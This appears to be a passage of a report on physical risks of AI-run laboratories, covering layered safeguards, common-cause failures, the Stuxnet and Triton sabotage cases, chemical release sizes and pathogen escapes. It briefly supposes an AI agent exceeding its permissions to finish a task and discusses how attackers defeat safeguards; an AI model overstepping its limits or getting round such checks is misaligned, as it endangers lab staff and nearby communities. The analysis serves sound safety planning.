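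Equipment design can also limit the harm from a failure. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* cites US public health guidance on sealed centrifuge rotors, which hold the contents if a tube breaks during a run. The seal works the same way whether the tube broke because of a bad command, a manufacturing flaw or a careless technician. For very hot processes, *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the total energy available and designing the equipment so that its materials could withstand the heat even if cooling failed completely.

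In my ranking of these barriers

, the ones that limit the hazard come first, because they work even against a fault that nobody foresaw.

### People who can stop a run

People decide what goes into most automated laboratories and can stop an experiment that is going wrong, but they aren't always watching. In the Toronto campaign, the agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, in which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. That was reasonable for a slow measurement on tiny samples, but would be much less so for a large heated reactor.

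Some processes are too fast for anyone to stop. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin (about 2,700 °C) within milliseconds. A person can intervene in a slow leak or a gradual rise in temperature, but equipment that heats this fast needs automatic protection.

The type of stop button also matters. The emergency stop in the Toronto software makes the system refuse new jobs, which is useful if the software is working properly. A physical button that cuts the power works even if an intruder controls the software. But cutting the power isn't always safe. It makes a heater safer, but it may stop the pump that cools a reaction. Staff need to know beforehand which state is safe for each experiment, and ideally the equipment should enter that state automatically when the power fails.

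Some systems require a person to approve each plan before the hardware moves. This can work well when an expert carefully reads the plan for an unusual experiment, but it works less well for the fiftieth routine plan of the day. *Safe-SDL* warns that human oversight can become a rubber stamp. It also suggests that laboratories reduce supervision once a system has completed enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. Such a record is weak evidence about rare accidents, because even 300 operations without an incident would be compatible with an incident rate of up to about 1% per operation (at 95% confidence). That rate is tolerable for dye spills but not for toxic gas releases.

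### Safeguards that fail together

Several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Imagine a laboratory with three safeguards, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million

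Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a power cut or a faulty sensor on which they all depend. The chance of that happening is:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or once in 1,000

The chance of three separate failures at the same moment is still less than one in a million, so it hardly affects the total. The shared cause has made all three safeguards about 1,000 times more likely to fail together, even though each is as reliable as before.

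Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable that one too. Replacing one of the three with a safeguard that the shared cause can't affect would help much more. All three would then fail together about once in 90,000 times. A laboratory with three software checks on one server would gain more from a cheap mechanical cut-out than from another check there.

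It is easy to overlook that a single cause can defeat several safeguards. In Toronto, nine of the 12 refusals came from checks on the laboratory's server and three from a program on the instrument's own PC. An intruder who took over the server could have removed its checks but would still have faced the program on the PC. The same number of checks would have given less protection if they had all been on the server. An AI agent can also be a shared cause of failure. If it misidentifies a liquid and records the mistake in the database, the command check, the simulation and the technician who reads the label may all rely on the wrong entry.

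Figures such as "once in 100" describe accidental failures. Engineers estimate them by testing many devices or counting failures in normal use. This works because the chance that a cut-out fails by accident doesn't depend on whether the reactor is full. An attacker, however, can choose a day when the reactor is full. The attacker can also look for the weakest safeguard, disable it first and wait until another is out of service for repair.

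A safeguard that the attacker controls may have a nearly 100% chance of failing, however reliable it is in ordinary use. If an attacker controlled two of the three safeguards in the example, the chance of a complete failure would rise from once in a million to about once in 100. If the third safeguard is a mechanical device that the attacker can't reach, its ordinary failure rate is still a fair guide. If an agent exceeds its permissions in order to finish a task, but doesn't want to cause harm, the risk is somewhere between that of an ordinary failure and that of a deliberate attack.

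### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet attack shows how far a capable attacker can get in sabotaging industrial equipment. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the machines' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts have estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

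Stuxnet showed that commands alone can physically break equipment. It also defeated several safeguards at once, because the people who might have stopped the machines relied on readings the attackers had falsified. Readings from an independent speed sensor with its own display would have been much harder to falsify.

The attack took enormous effort. The attackers knew the plant in detail, spent years on the work and reportedly practised on centrifuges of the same type. They also had to get the program into a plant that wasn't connected to the internet. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially accepted responsibility.

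Even then, the known result was broken equipment. The centrifuges contained a toxic gas, but at well below atmospheric pressure, so a cracked machine would tend to suck air in before it let much gas out. There is no confirmed report of harm to people outside the plant. The attackers may not have intended such harm, so the outcome is only modest evidence about what a more destructive attacker could do.

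### Triton

The Triton attack is more relevant to safeguards because it targeted the safety system itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment over an attack on a foreign refinery between May and September 2017. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors accused Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, and others of installing malicious software on the refinery's safety controllers, the computers that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. The account that follows rests largely on the prosecutors' allegations, which no court had tested when they announced the charges.

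The software was meant to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. According to Urgent Communications' *Indictment of Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm*, the controllers monitored systems for burning fuel and recovering sulphur, and a malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas. Disabling the controllers wouldn't have caused an accident by itself, but it would have removed the protection the refinery needed if something else failed or the attackers then caused a failure.

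The attack failed because the malicious software caused a fault and the safety system responded by shutting the refinery down. The attackers tried again with a version customised for the controllers. Dark Reading reports that this version copied itself to other controllers of the same type within hours, until a safety feature detected a problem and triggered a second emergency shutdown. Several weeks later, Gladkikh allegedly returned to the company's office network to find out how the refinery had responded.

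The shutdowns show the value of equipment that goes into a safe state when it detects a fault in itself. The refinery's safety didn't depend on an alert employee catching the attackers. But the speed at which the software spread shows how a single attack can affect several identical safety controllers, and a more careful version might not have caused a fault. We can't estimate from one failed campaign how often a safety system would prevent an accident.

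Triton also took months of work by people with support from a state institute, and it still failed. AI could reduce that effort, as it did in the attack on the Monterrey water utility. Making the software work on a particular safety controller without triggering a shutdown was probably the harder task in the Triton attack. An agent could help with that too, especially if it had a copy of the controller to practise on, but there is no public case of an AI agent doing so.

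Most laboratories have nothing as elaborate as a refinery's safety controllers. Their protection against overheating is often a small mechanical cut-out with no software or network connection. An attack like Triton couldn't reach such a device, but the cut-out gives no protection if it has broken and nobody has checked it.

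## How large could a chemical release from a laboratory be?

If the cut-out and every other safeguard have failed, the harm depends mostly on how much of the chemical was present. Most laboratories hold hazardous chemicals in grams or kilograms. A release of that size can kill or maim people in the room and may force an evacuation of the building, but it would rarely hurt anyone in the street. The chemical disasters that killed people across whole districts involved tonnes. Some research sites hold much larger quantities in pilot plants, bulk stores and gas supplies, and an agent that could reach those would be far more dangerous.

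### From a well to a railway tank car

US process-safety rules give a rough indication of how much of a chemical could cause a disaster. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2020) sets requirements for preventing catastrophic releases from any process that involves a listed chemical at or above a threshold quantity. The *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, puts the threshold at 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for pure ammonia, two of the most common industrial chemicals. The lowest threshold on the list is 100 pounds, or about 45 kg.

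The table compares these thresholds with some typical quantities. Apart from the thresholds, the figures are orders of magnitude.

| Quantity | Approximate mass (kg) |
|---|---|
| One drop in GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo | 0.00002 |
| A bottle of solvent | 1 to 4 |
| All 36,000 of GPT-5's recipes together | 3 |
| A large cylinder of chlorine or ammonia | Tens |
| US threshold for chlorine | 680 |
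| US threshold for ammonia | 4,500 |
| A railway tank car of chlorine | Tens of thousands |
| A large ammonia tank at a fertiliser plant | 10 million or more |

GPT-5's whole campaign used about as much liquid as one large solvent bottle holds. Even if the liquid had been toxic and an agent had somehow spilled all of it at once, the release would have been no larger than a spill from that bottle. The thresholds are roughly ten to a hundred times what a single large cylinder holds, and a big industrial tank holds thousands of times more than the thresholds.

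A release cannot exceed the amount of chemical present, whether the cause is sabotage or carelessness. A saboteur could target the most dangerous container, or several at once, so the worst case is the release of all the stock the agent can reach, rather than the contents of one flask.

A quantity below the threshold limits how many people a chemical can harm, but it can still be deadly. In 1996, a few drops of a mercury compound went through the glove of Karen Wetterhahn, an American chemist. She died the following year, and nobody else was hurt.

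### Texas Tech and the University of Hawaii

Two well-investigated accidents show how much harm laboratory quantities of chemicals can do. The US Chemical Safety Board's official report, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, describes an accident on 7 January 2010, when an explosive compound detonated while a graduate student was working with it. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The report mentions no other injuries.

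The students had been making the compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. To get enough for all their tests, they made about 10 grams at once without consulting the professors in charge. The professors had told some students about a 100-milligram limit, but nobody had written it down, and none of the students the board interviewed understood it to be strict.

After the accident, a safety review board recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams for all the universities in the research programme. Under the US Navy guidelines it used, that amount can injure someone but not permanently. Texas Tech's researchers chose a limit of 50 milligrams for themselves. The student was stirring about 5 grams, half of the 10-gram batch, when it detonated. That was roughly 10 times the Navy's figure and would have fitted in a tablespoon.

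The same research groups had a warning about three years earlier, when a student mixed up units and accidentally made 30 grams of an explosive material. The professor found out at a group meeting and immediately split it into smaller amounts. GPT-5 also made a unit error at Ginkgo, where the only result was a plate with too few sugars. Limiting the size of the robot's supply bottle is much safer than relying on an agent or a student to remember a limit, because an agent that made the same mistake with an explosive could cause a serious accident if the bottle held enough material.

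The accident at the University of Hawaii affected a larger area. On 16 March 2016, a 50-litre tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded beside a postdoctoral researcher who was using the mixture to grow bacteria. She lost an arm, suffered burns to her face and temporarily lost her hearing. The blast wrecked the laboratory and damaged neighbouring laboratories and hallways. UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)* puts the damage to the laboratory at about $800,000. The university hired the UC Center for Laboratory Safety to investigate, and the center's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) concluded that a static discharge had probably ignited the gas.

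Investigators estimated that the tank contained only about 18 grams of hydrogen and that the explosion released as much energy as roughly 70 grams of TNT. The general US threshold for flammable gases is 10,000 pounds, about 250,000 times the amount of hydrogen in the tank. All the known harm occurred inside the building.

People missed the danger here too. The researcher had previously used a vessel of less than 4 litres, and the group moved to the larger tank without documenting a risk analysis. A safety inspector visited in January but worked from a checklist that didn't cover the tank. The day before the explosion, the gas in the smaller vessel ignited and singed the dishes inside. The researcher reported it, and her supervisor strongly advised her not to use that vessel again, but work with the large tank continued. An automated laboratory would make the same mistake if it logged such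 an ignition as a failed run and carried on.

### How often do laboratory accidents kill people?

No country seems to have a complete count of laboratory accidents, but partial counts suggest that they are common and rarely kill more than one person. The Chemical Safety Board's *Laboratory Incidents* lists 261 chemical incidents in the United States between January 2001 and the summer of 2018, with 10 deaths and 489 injuries. Its broad definition of a laboratory includes school classrooms and even demonstrations in churches.

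Four of the ten deaths were at T2 Laboratories in Florida, which was a small chemical plant rather than a laboratory. The other six were in separate incidents. No incident on the list injured more than 20 people.

The board collected its cases from sources such as news reports and a federal reporting centre, and it did not verify all of them. Many small accidents are certainly missing, but this matters less for estimating the maximum size of a release, because an accident that killed people outside a laboratory would have been hard to overlook. The list doesn't include how much material was involved or how far it spread, so it isn't direct evidence that larger quantities did more harm.

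The figures from China are similar. A study covered by Chemistry World found 110 publicly reported laboratory accidents in mainland China between 2000 and 2019, with at least 10 deaths and 102 injuries. The worst may have been the December 2018 explosion at Beijing Jiaotong University, which killed three students, according to *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD*.

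The Chinese count must be far too low. South Korea, a much smaller country, had 140 reported laboratory accidents in 2018 alone, a figure cited in *Fire Safety Knowledge of Firefighting Equipment among Local and Foreign University Students*. The gap is probably due more to differences in reporting than in safety.

Explosions in general are much deadlier than laboratory accidents. *Incidence, casualties and risk characteristics of civilian explosion blast injury in China* counts 2,098 explosions in a government database between January 2000 and April 2017, with 15,788 deaths, or more than seven per explosion. The laboratory study found about one death for every 11 accidents. The two sources select cases differently, and the government database probably leans towards serious accidents, so the true gap may be smaller. But selection is unlikely to explain all of an eightyfold difference.

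There seems to be no official investigation of a chemical accident in a self-driving laboratory. The closest thing is a list of overheated reactions and robot collisions in *Safe-SDL*, which gives no dates or casualties. A better-documented case comes from an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where local officials said in December 2018 that an automated machine had punctured a can holding about 250 grams of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. A small release can therefore affect dozens of people if they share air, though an irritant spray is much less dangerous than many laboratory chemicals.

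### Bhopal

The worst chemical accident in history shows what a release can do when the quantity is not limited to what a laboratory holds. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The gas spread through the surrounding city while people slept. Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,800 to more than 15,000, and several hundred thousand people were injured.

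OSHA's process-safety rules now apply to US plants with at least 250 pounds of that chemical. The release was about 350 times that amount, and about 40,000 times the contents of a one-kilogram bottle.

The cause is still disputed. Union Carbide has long said that an employee sabotaged the tank, while Indian investigators and many others blame the plant's design and poor maintenance. Several of the plant's safeguards were out of service that night. Whichever account is right, the size of the disaster depended on the decision to store so much of the chemical next to people's homes.

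### Between the bench and the street

A vapour becomes less concentrated at each stage of its journey out of a building. Suppose that 100 grams of a liquid evaporates in a laboratory with a volume of 100 cubic metres. Once the vapour has mixed with the air in the room, the concentration is:

100 g ÷ 100 m³ = 1 gram per cubic metre

The vapor is much more concentrated beside the spill before it mixes with the room air, so the person at the bench is in the most danger. This is why chemists handle volatile materials in a fume hood.

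If the ventilation supplies enough fresh air to fill the room ten times an hour, about 37% of the vapour is left after six minutes and less than 1% after half an hour. If the fans stop and air leaks in and out at, say, half a roomful an hour, nearly 80% is left after half an hour. A ventilation failure makes the accident much worse for anyone who stays in the room, but it also slows the escape of vapour to the outside. An agent that shut down the fans in a chemistry building would mostly endanger the people inside it.

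Outdoors, the wind dilutes the vapour that the fans remove. This room's exhaust carries about 0.28 cubic metres of air a second. A light wind of 3 metres a second, blowing through a plume 10 metres wide and 10 metres high, carries 300 cubic metres a second. That is roughly 1,000 times as much air, so the vapour's concentration falls to about a thousandth of what it was in the room. It keeps falling as the plume travels and widens.

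Larger releases reach further, but the distance grows more slowly than the quantity. A plume gets both wider and taller as it moves away, so in a simple model the concentration falls with the square of the distance:

concentration ∝ release rate ÷ distance²

A release 100 times as large, over the same period, is therefore dangerous about 10 times as far away. If 1 kg of a gas were dangerous out to 20 metres, 40 tonnes would be dangerous out to about 4 km. The affected area grows with the square of the distance, so the number of people in danger is roughly proportional to the quantity released.

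Real plumes don't follow this model exactly. Buildings can trap vapour, the weather changes how quickly it mixes, and gases heavier than air stay near the ground and dilute more slowly. If the building's fresh-air intake is close to its exhaust, some of the vapour may come back in. These effects could change the result severalfold or more, but an industrial tank holds thousands of times as much as a laboratory bottle.

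### Why fire makes a small accident larger

A fire can spread an accident from one vessel to the rest of the room. The heat evaporates liquids that would otherwise have stayed in their bottles, bursts sealed containers and may damage the ventilation. The size of the possible release then depends on the laboratory's whole stock, including chemicals that the agent could not have reached over a network.

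Ten people needed treatment for inhaling chlorine after a 2009 fire at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Chemistry World. Fires also cause much more damage to buildings than most spills do. The Chemical Safety Board reports that a June 2010 fire at Southern Illinois University cost about $1 million.

The Hawaii explosion could also have started a fire. It knocked over an open oxygen cylinder from another experiment, and the oxygen emptied into the wrecked room. Materials burn much more fiercely in extra oxygen. The investigators thought it fortunate that no fire started.

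Smoke from a large fire can reach people outside, although hot smoke rises and is diluted by the air. The water used to fight the fire can carry chemicals further. In 1986, run-off from fighting a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel, Switzerland, washed pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish far downstream. That warehouse stored over 1,000 tonnes of chemicals, so a laboratory fire would do far less harm, but even a small spill can leave the site through a drain.

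Automatic sprinklers, fire-resistant cabinets and a strict limit on the solvent kept in the room help contain a fire. The solvent limit still works if the sprinklers fail.

### Pilot plants, bulk stores and gas supplies

The argument that laboratories hold too little to cause a large release fails for some equipment they use or sit beside. A pilot plant, for example, is a small production line that engineers use to test a process before building the full-size version. Its vessels may hold hundreds or thousands of litres, and the process is still new enough that it may behave unexpectedly.

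The explosion at T2 Laboratories on 19 December 2007 shows how far harm can spread when a process is scaled up beyond laboratory size. The company had developed its process for making a fuel additive in a one-litre vessel, but despite its name, it was by then running the process commercially in a reactor of about 9,000 litres. The reactor exploded when the cooling system couldn't remove heat fast enough. Four people died, and the Chemical Safety Board's full investigation counted 32 injured, although the Board's later list gives fewer than half as many injuries. Of the 32, 28 were working at neighbouring businesses, and debris landed up to a mile away.

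Craig Merlic, who led the Hawaii investigation, told Chemistry World that the explosions in Hawaii and at Texas Tech, and a 2008 fire at UCLA that killed the research assistant Sheri Sangji, all resulted from a failure to scale up properly. An automated laboratory could scale up safely, because its software can be set to pause for human approval whenever a quantity exceeds its previous maximum. But an agent that simply multiplies the quantities in a recipe would repeat the error, because larger vessels lose heat less easily.

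Bulk stores are the second exception. A research campus may keep drums of solvent or waste in a separate building, with far more material than any single laboratory. People usually move the drums by hand, so an agent would have little direct control over them. The risk increases if a laboratory connects a drum to a robot by a pipe and pump so that nobody has to refill bottles. If the pump doesn't stop, it can overfill a small vessel on the bench and spill most of the drum.

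A gas leak continues until someone closes the valve or the supply runs out, so the size of the supply matters more than the size of the instrument. In 1988, a single cylinder of an explosive gas mixture killed three people and disabled a fourth at an analytical laboratory in New Jersey, according to the UC Center for Laboratory Safety. Larger supplies may stand outside and feed a whole building. Even a nontoxic gas such as nitrogen can kill if enough of it leaks into a closed room to push out the oxygen. A mechanical valve that closes when the flow is too high, or a small orifice that restricts the flow, limits such a leak whatever the software does.

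US law draws the boundary between a laboratory and a plant in a similar place. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules for preventing chemical accidents set their own thresholds. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a site need not count chemicals used in a laboratory under a technically qualified person's supervision. The exemption doesn't cover specialty chemical production, pilot-plant work or anything done outside the laboratory. OSHA's separate standard for laboratories defines laboratory scale as work in containers that one person can easily and safely handle.

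That definition made sense when people carried all the containers, but a robot can move a large number of small bottles, and it can also draw from a tank that no person could lift. For a laboratory run by an AI agent, a better test is how much material could reach the equipment if the agent left every valve it controls open and every pump running. A release of a few kilograms would probably be a disaster only for the people nearby. If a few tonnes could reach the equipment, the site needs the safeguards of a chemical plant.

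## Could a pathogen escape if a building's controls were attacked?

A pathogen could escape if someone attacked a building's controls, but the attack alone would rarely be enough. It would have to hit one of the few laboratories that hold a dangerous pathogen, probably while someone had a container open, and other layers of protection would have to fail. No known escape began with a cyberattack. Most began with human error, and a few infected people who had never been near a laboratory.

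### Why a small amount can be enough

Unlike a chemical, a pathogen can multiply after it escapes. A laboratory worker might breathe in a droplet too small to see, go home feeling well, carrying the pathogen past the building's walls and filters, and infect their family some days later.

Suppose each infected person infects two others on average, so R0 is 2. The first case leads to 2 more, those lead to 4, and the tenth round brings:

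2¹⁰ = 1,024 new infections

The growth continues until people become immune, change their behaviour or isolate the sick.

Even with an R0 of 2, an escape can die out, because with many diseases most people infect nobody and a few infect many others. If four in five people infected nobody and the fifth infected ten, R0 would be 2, but 80% of escapes that infected a single worker would end with that worker. A string of laboratory infections that went no further is therefore only mildly reassuring, because the next one might spread.

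Some dangerous pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, hardly spread between people. With these pathogens, the amount released matters much as it does for a chemical, because only people exposed to the escaped material fall ill.

### How many laboratories hold such a pathogen?

Most laboratories hold nothing that could start an outbreak. Chemistry laboratories usually have no pathogens, and the AI-run biology laboratories described earlier worked with DNA, enzymes and bacterial extracts.

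High-containment laboratories are a small minority of those that handle microbes. Reed and Dunaway report more than 200,000 US laboratories at biosafety level 2 or above. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 3,515 level 3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1% of them in the United States. That is about 1,660 US laboratories, less than 1% of Reed and Dunaway's total.

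Level 4 laboratories are rarer still, though nobody seems to know exactly how many there are. The same count found 110 worldwide, another found 69 (including some under construction), and the World Health Organization reported 43. In 2009, GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

The biosafety level is an imperfect guide to the risk of an outbreak. Health authorities also sort pathogens into four risk groups. Garbuglia and colleagues explain that those in group 3 can kill the person they infect but pose a low risk to the community, while those in group 4 pose a high risk to both. These categories are broad, however, and group 3 usually includes the virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease that spread internationally in 2003.

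Staff can also carry germs home from Level 2 laboratories. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) describes a salmonella outbreak among students and staff of microbiology laboratories in 38 US states. Building controls had little to do with the outbreak, which caused 109 infections. Some children who lived with the students and staff also fell ill.

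### The layers of containment

High-containment laboratories use several layers of protection, and only some depend on electricity or building automation. The table shows the usual arrangement, although laboratories differ.

| Layer | What it does | Does it need power or building automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed containers | Keep samples closed in | No. A freezer needs power, but a tube that thaws is still closed |
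| Biological safety cabinet | Draws air away from the worker and filters it | Power for the fan, and sometimes the building's exhaust |
| Inward airflow | Keeps air from drifting out of the laboratory | Yes, often both |
| Exhaust filters | Trap particles in the air that leaves | Not to trap particles |
| Walls and double doors | Slow the movement of air between rooms | Mostly no, though the locks may be electronic |
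| Waste treatment | Kills pathogens with heat or chemicals | Usually, though staff can often hold the waste back |
| Protective equipment | Keeps the pathogen off skin and out of lungs | Mostly no, but some respirators and suits need an air supply |
| Medical monitoring | Finds and isolates infected workers | No |

The safety cabinet is the layer of protection closest to the worker. If its fan stops, the worker soon loses that protection but can close the tubes and leave. A loss of ventilation is therefore much more dangerous during an experiment than at night, when the samples are in a freezer, even though the usual concern is about unattended equipment.

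Inward airflow is a backup for the cabinet. The fans take slightly more air out of the laboratory than they put in, so air leaks in from the corridor rather than out. Losing this airflow can release a pathogen only if one is in the room's air.

An exhaust filter is a dense mat of fine fibres that traps particles whether or not a computer is working. An agent can't remove it over a network. But the filter won't protect people if it is torn, badly fitted or missing, so people have to test it.

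A waste treatment system that stops working is usually a nuisance, because the waste stays in its tank. The greater risk is that inadequately treated waste leaves the building because staff believe the treatment worked. Laboratories can guard against this without relying on the control system's records by running a harmless, hardy microbe through the process and checking that it died.

Medical monitoring can limit the harm after every physical barrier has failed. Staff who develop a fever report it, and a doctor can test and isolate them. This works well for diseases such as SARS, which people mostly pass on once they are clearly ill, but less well for influenza, which people can spread shortly before they feel unwell.

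An attack on building automation could disrupt several layers of protection at once (a common-cause failure), but sealed tubes, exhaust filters, most protective equipment and access to a doctor would remain. How much protection was left would depend on what people were doing at the time.

### The Crawford analysis

Crawford and colleagues have made one of the most detailed studies of what a cyberattack could do to a high-containment laboratory. They listed the networked systems these laboratories use, from experiment planning to data storage, and considered what would happen if an outsider read each system's information, altered it or stopped the system from working. They drew on published literature and a risk-assessment guide from the US standards agency.

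They traced two of the most serious outcomes to building automation. If an attack upset the air pressure or airflow between hazardous and less hazardous areas, workers could be exposed to a pathogen. The pathogen could then reach the community through an infected worker or by escaping the building directly. They also said that electronic doors might lock and trap staff inside.

Crawford and colleagues did a qualitative analysis. They did not attack a laboratory, measure airflow or estimate how likely any outcome was. They also considered the most connected version of each device, such as a freezer with remote monitoring and a digital inventory instead of a basic one. This helps identify what might go wrong, but it describes a laboratory with more exposed equipment than most.

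The finding that most biological safety cabinets were offline is more reassuring, because an attacker usually couldn't switch one off directly. But an offline cabinet still relies on the building's power and can be sensitive to the airflow around it.

The analysis did not cover laboratories that work with live animals. These may be harder to make safe quickly, because a worker can close a tube but can't stop an infected animal from exhaling the pathogen.

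Reed and Dunaway had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. They argued that tampering with ventilation could expose anyone in the building or let a pathogen out, and that tampering with waste treatment could send live microbes into the sewers. They proposed the word "cyberbiosafety" for this kind of problem. Their argument also lacks experimental evidence. *Cyber-biological convergence* appeared in 2024, a year after the Crawford analysis, but its literature search ended in October 2022, so it doesn't cover later research.

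A controlled test would be more informative than another list of possible harms. Engineers could release a harmless tracer in an empty laboratory, disrupt the building's controls and measure how much of it reached the corridor and the outside air.

### When the power failed

Accidental failures of power and ventilation are the closest thing to such a test. The best known was in June 2007 at the Atlanta campus of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. According to CDC (2007), a power surge, probably from a lightning strike, tripped a circuit breaker and cut power to a laboratory building for 60 minutes. GAO reported that the outage shut down the system that kept air flowing inwards at the CDC's newest level 4 facility.

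The backup power failed too. Relias Media's *Is it safe?* reports that only batteries were left, to power things like emergency lighting and the lifts. CDC said nobody inside or outside had been in danger, because the building had several levels of containment and most of its physical security didn't need electricity.

CDC's reassurance is credible, despite its obvious interest in giving it, because the facility was not yet fully operational and probably held little or nothing dangerous. For the same reason, we can learn almost nothing from the outage about what would have happened with a pathogen on the bench. The outage does show that even a very experienced operator can lose inward airflow and backup power together. GAO later reviewed this outage alongside another at CDC's high-containment laboratories in 2008.

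*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents, including two other cases. In 2004, an infrastructure accident at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland exposed nobody. In 2005, a laboratory at the University of North Carolina lost containment while working with tuberculosis, and nobody was infected. The second case is more reassuring because tuberculosis spreads through the air, but the list doesn't describe what failed or for how long.

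More data are available on containment failures in general. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports that US laboratories sent to the CDC between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of these (1.7%) involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else.

The 639 reports include no onward infections, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (at 95% confidence). The reports also cover an ordinary mix of pathogens, many of which hardly spread between people, and an attacker could choose a laboratory with pathogens that spread more easily. A power outage is easy to notice because the lights go out and people stop work. Someone who controlled the building's computers might be able to hide the problem for longer, so a simple pressure gauge beside the laboratory door, with no network connection, is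 a valuable safeguard.

### Sverdlovsk, SARS, Pirbright and Lanzhou

Past escapes show how far a pathogen can get once containment has failed.

| Escape | Broad cause | Known infections | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 (anthrax) | Missing exhaust filter | Dozens of deaths, perhaps over 100 | Almost no spread between people |
| Singapore, August 2003 (SARS) | Procedural error | 1 | No onward infection |
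| Taiwan, December 2003 (SARS) | Procedural error | 1 | No onward infection |
| Beijing, April 2004 (SARS) | Procedural error | 11, with 1 death | Health authorities traced and isolated contacts |
| Pirbright, UK, 2007 (foot-and-mouth disease) | Leaking drains | Livestock at four sites | Farmers' herds were slaughtered |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 (brucellosis) | Expired disinfectant | 10,528 | Little or no spread between people |

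Sverdlovsk is the clearest case of a pathogen leaving through the air. A plant there made anthrax for Soviet weapons. Manheim and Lewis explain that workers removed a filter for cleaning and that, after a miscommunication, the plant ran without it. They put the deaths at more than 100, but other published counts are around 66. People died as far as about 4 km downwind.

No network command could have removed that filter. But a control system might have prevented the disaster, because a missing filter changes the air pressure in the duct, and a simple interlock triggered by that change could have stopped the plant. Networked controls can therefore prevent some of the releases that people would otherwise cause, though they also add a new way for a release to happen.

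The Lanzhou escape infected by far the most people. A factory there was making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people normally catch from livestock. The disease causes fever and sometimes lasting joint pain but seldom kills. Blacksell and colleagues attribute the escape to expired disinfectant, which left live bacteria in the factory's waste air over several weeks.

The Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou releases both came from production plants, which grew bacteria in far larger amounts than a research laboratory normally does. Neither anthrax nor brucellosis spreads readily between people, so the number of victims depended on how much bacteria escaped and for how long. An agent that disrupted an ordinary research laboratory's ventilation for an hour could not cause a release on that scale with the same pathogens, because the laboratory wouldn't hold enough bacteria.

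The SARS infections were different, because one infected researcher was enough to carry the virus out of the laboratory. In Singapore and Taiwan, the researcher infected nobody else, although Blacksell and colleagues record 84 people exposed in Singapore and 74 in Taiwan. In Beijing, the virus spread to relatives and carers, and 747 people were exposed. Manheim and Lewis report that one researcher's mother died, and they cite differing counts of how many people caught the virus outside the laboratory.

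The three SARS escapes exposed 905 people and infected 13. All three stayed small because the world was on alert for SARS and because patients were most infectious when obviously ill. A pathogen that was infectious earlier in the illness, or that doctors weren't looking for, could have spread much further before anyone connected the cases to a laboratory.

At Pirbright, two laboratories that handled foot-and-mouth virus shared old drains that carried waste to a final treatment stage. The waste had already been treated once, but staff knew that this wasn't enough to make it safe. According to Manheim and Lewis, an independent review concluded that the pipes had very likely leaked virus into the ground. The virus reached nearby farms, and the UK restricted meat exports for several months. It almost never infects people, so the harm was to farming. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated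 in the wild, which gave investigators an unusually good clue to its source.

Passive barriers such as drains and filters need no power, so a network command can't disable them. They still need maintenance, and both have failed through neglect, the drains at Pirbright and a filter at Sverdlovsk.

### What usually goes wrong

The review by Blacksell and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary accidents than a handful of famous cases. They searched journals, databases and media reports in three languages for the period from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped.

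They attributed 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors, a broad category that includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a dish of bacteria. Needle injuries accounted for 7.4% and spills for 7.1%. One type of salmonella caused 150 of the roughly 214 infections from procedural errors. Without that type, procedural errors account for about 41% of the remaining infections, which still makes them the largest known cause.

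Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Three extra years can't explain such a large increase, so they probably found more of the older cases too. They again identified needle injuries and poor use of protective equipment as major risks.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent these accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, mostly among highly educated people who had worked with pathogens for years. Pipetting is repetitive, and Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments with fluorescent dye in which people made 1 to 26 errors per 1,000 steps.

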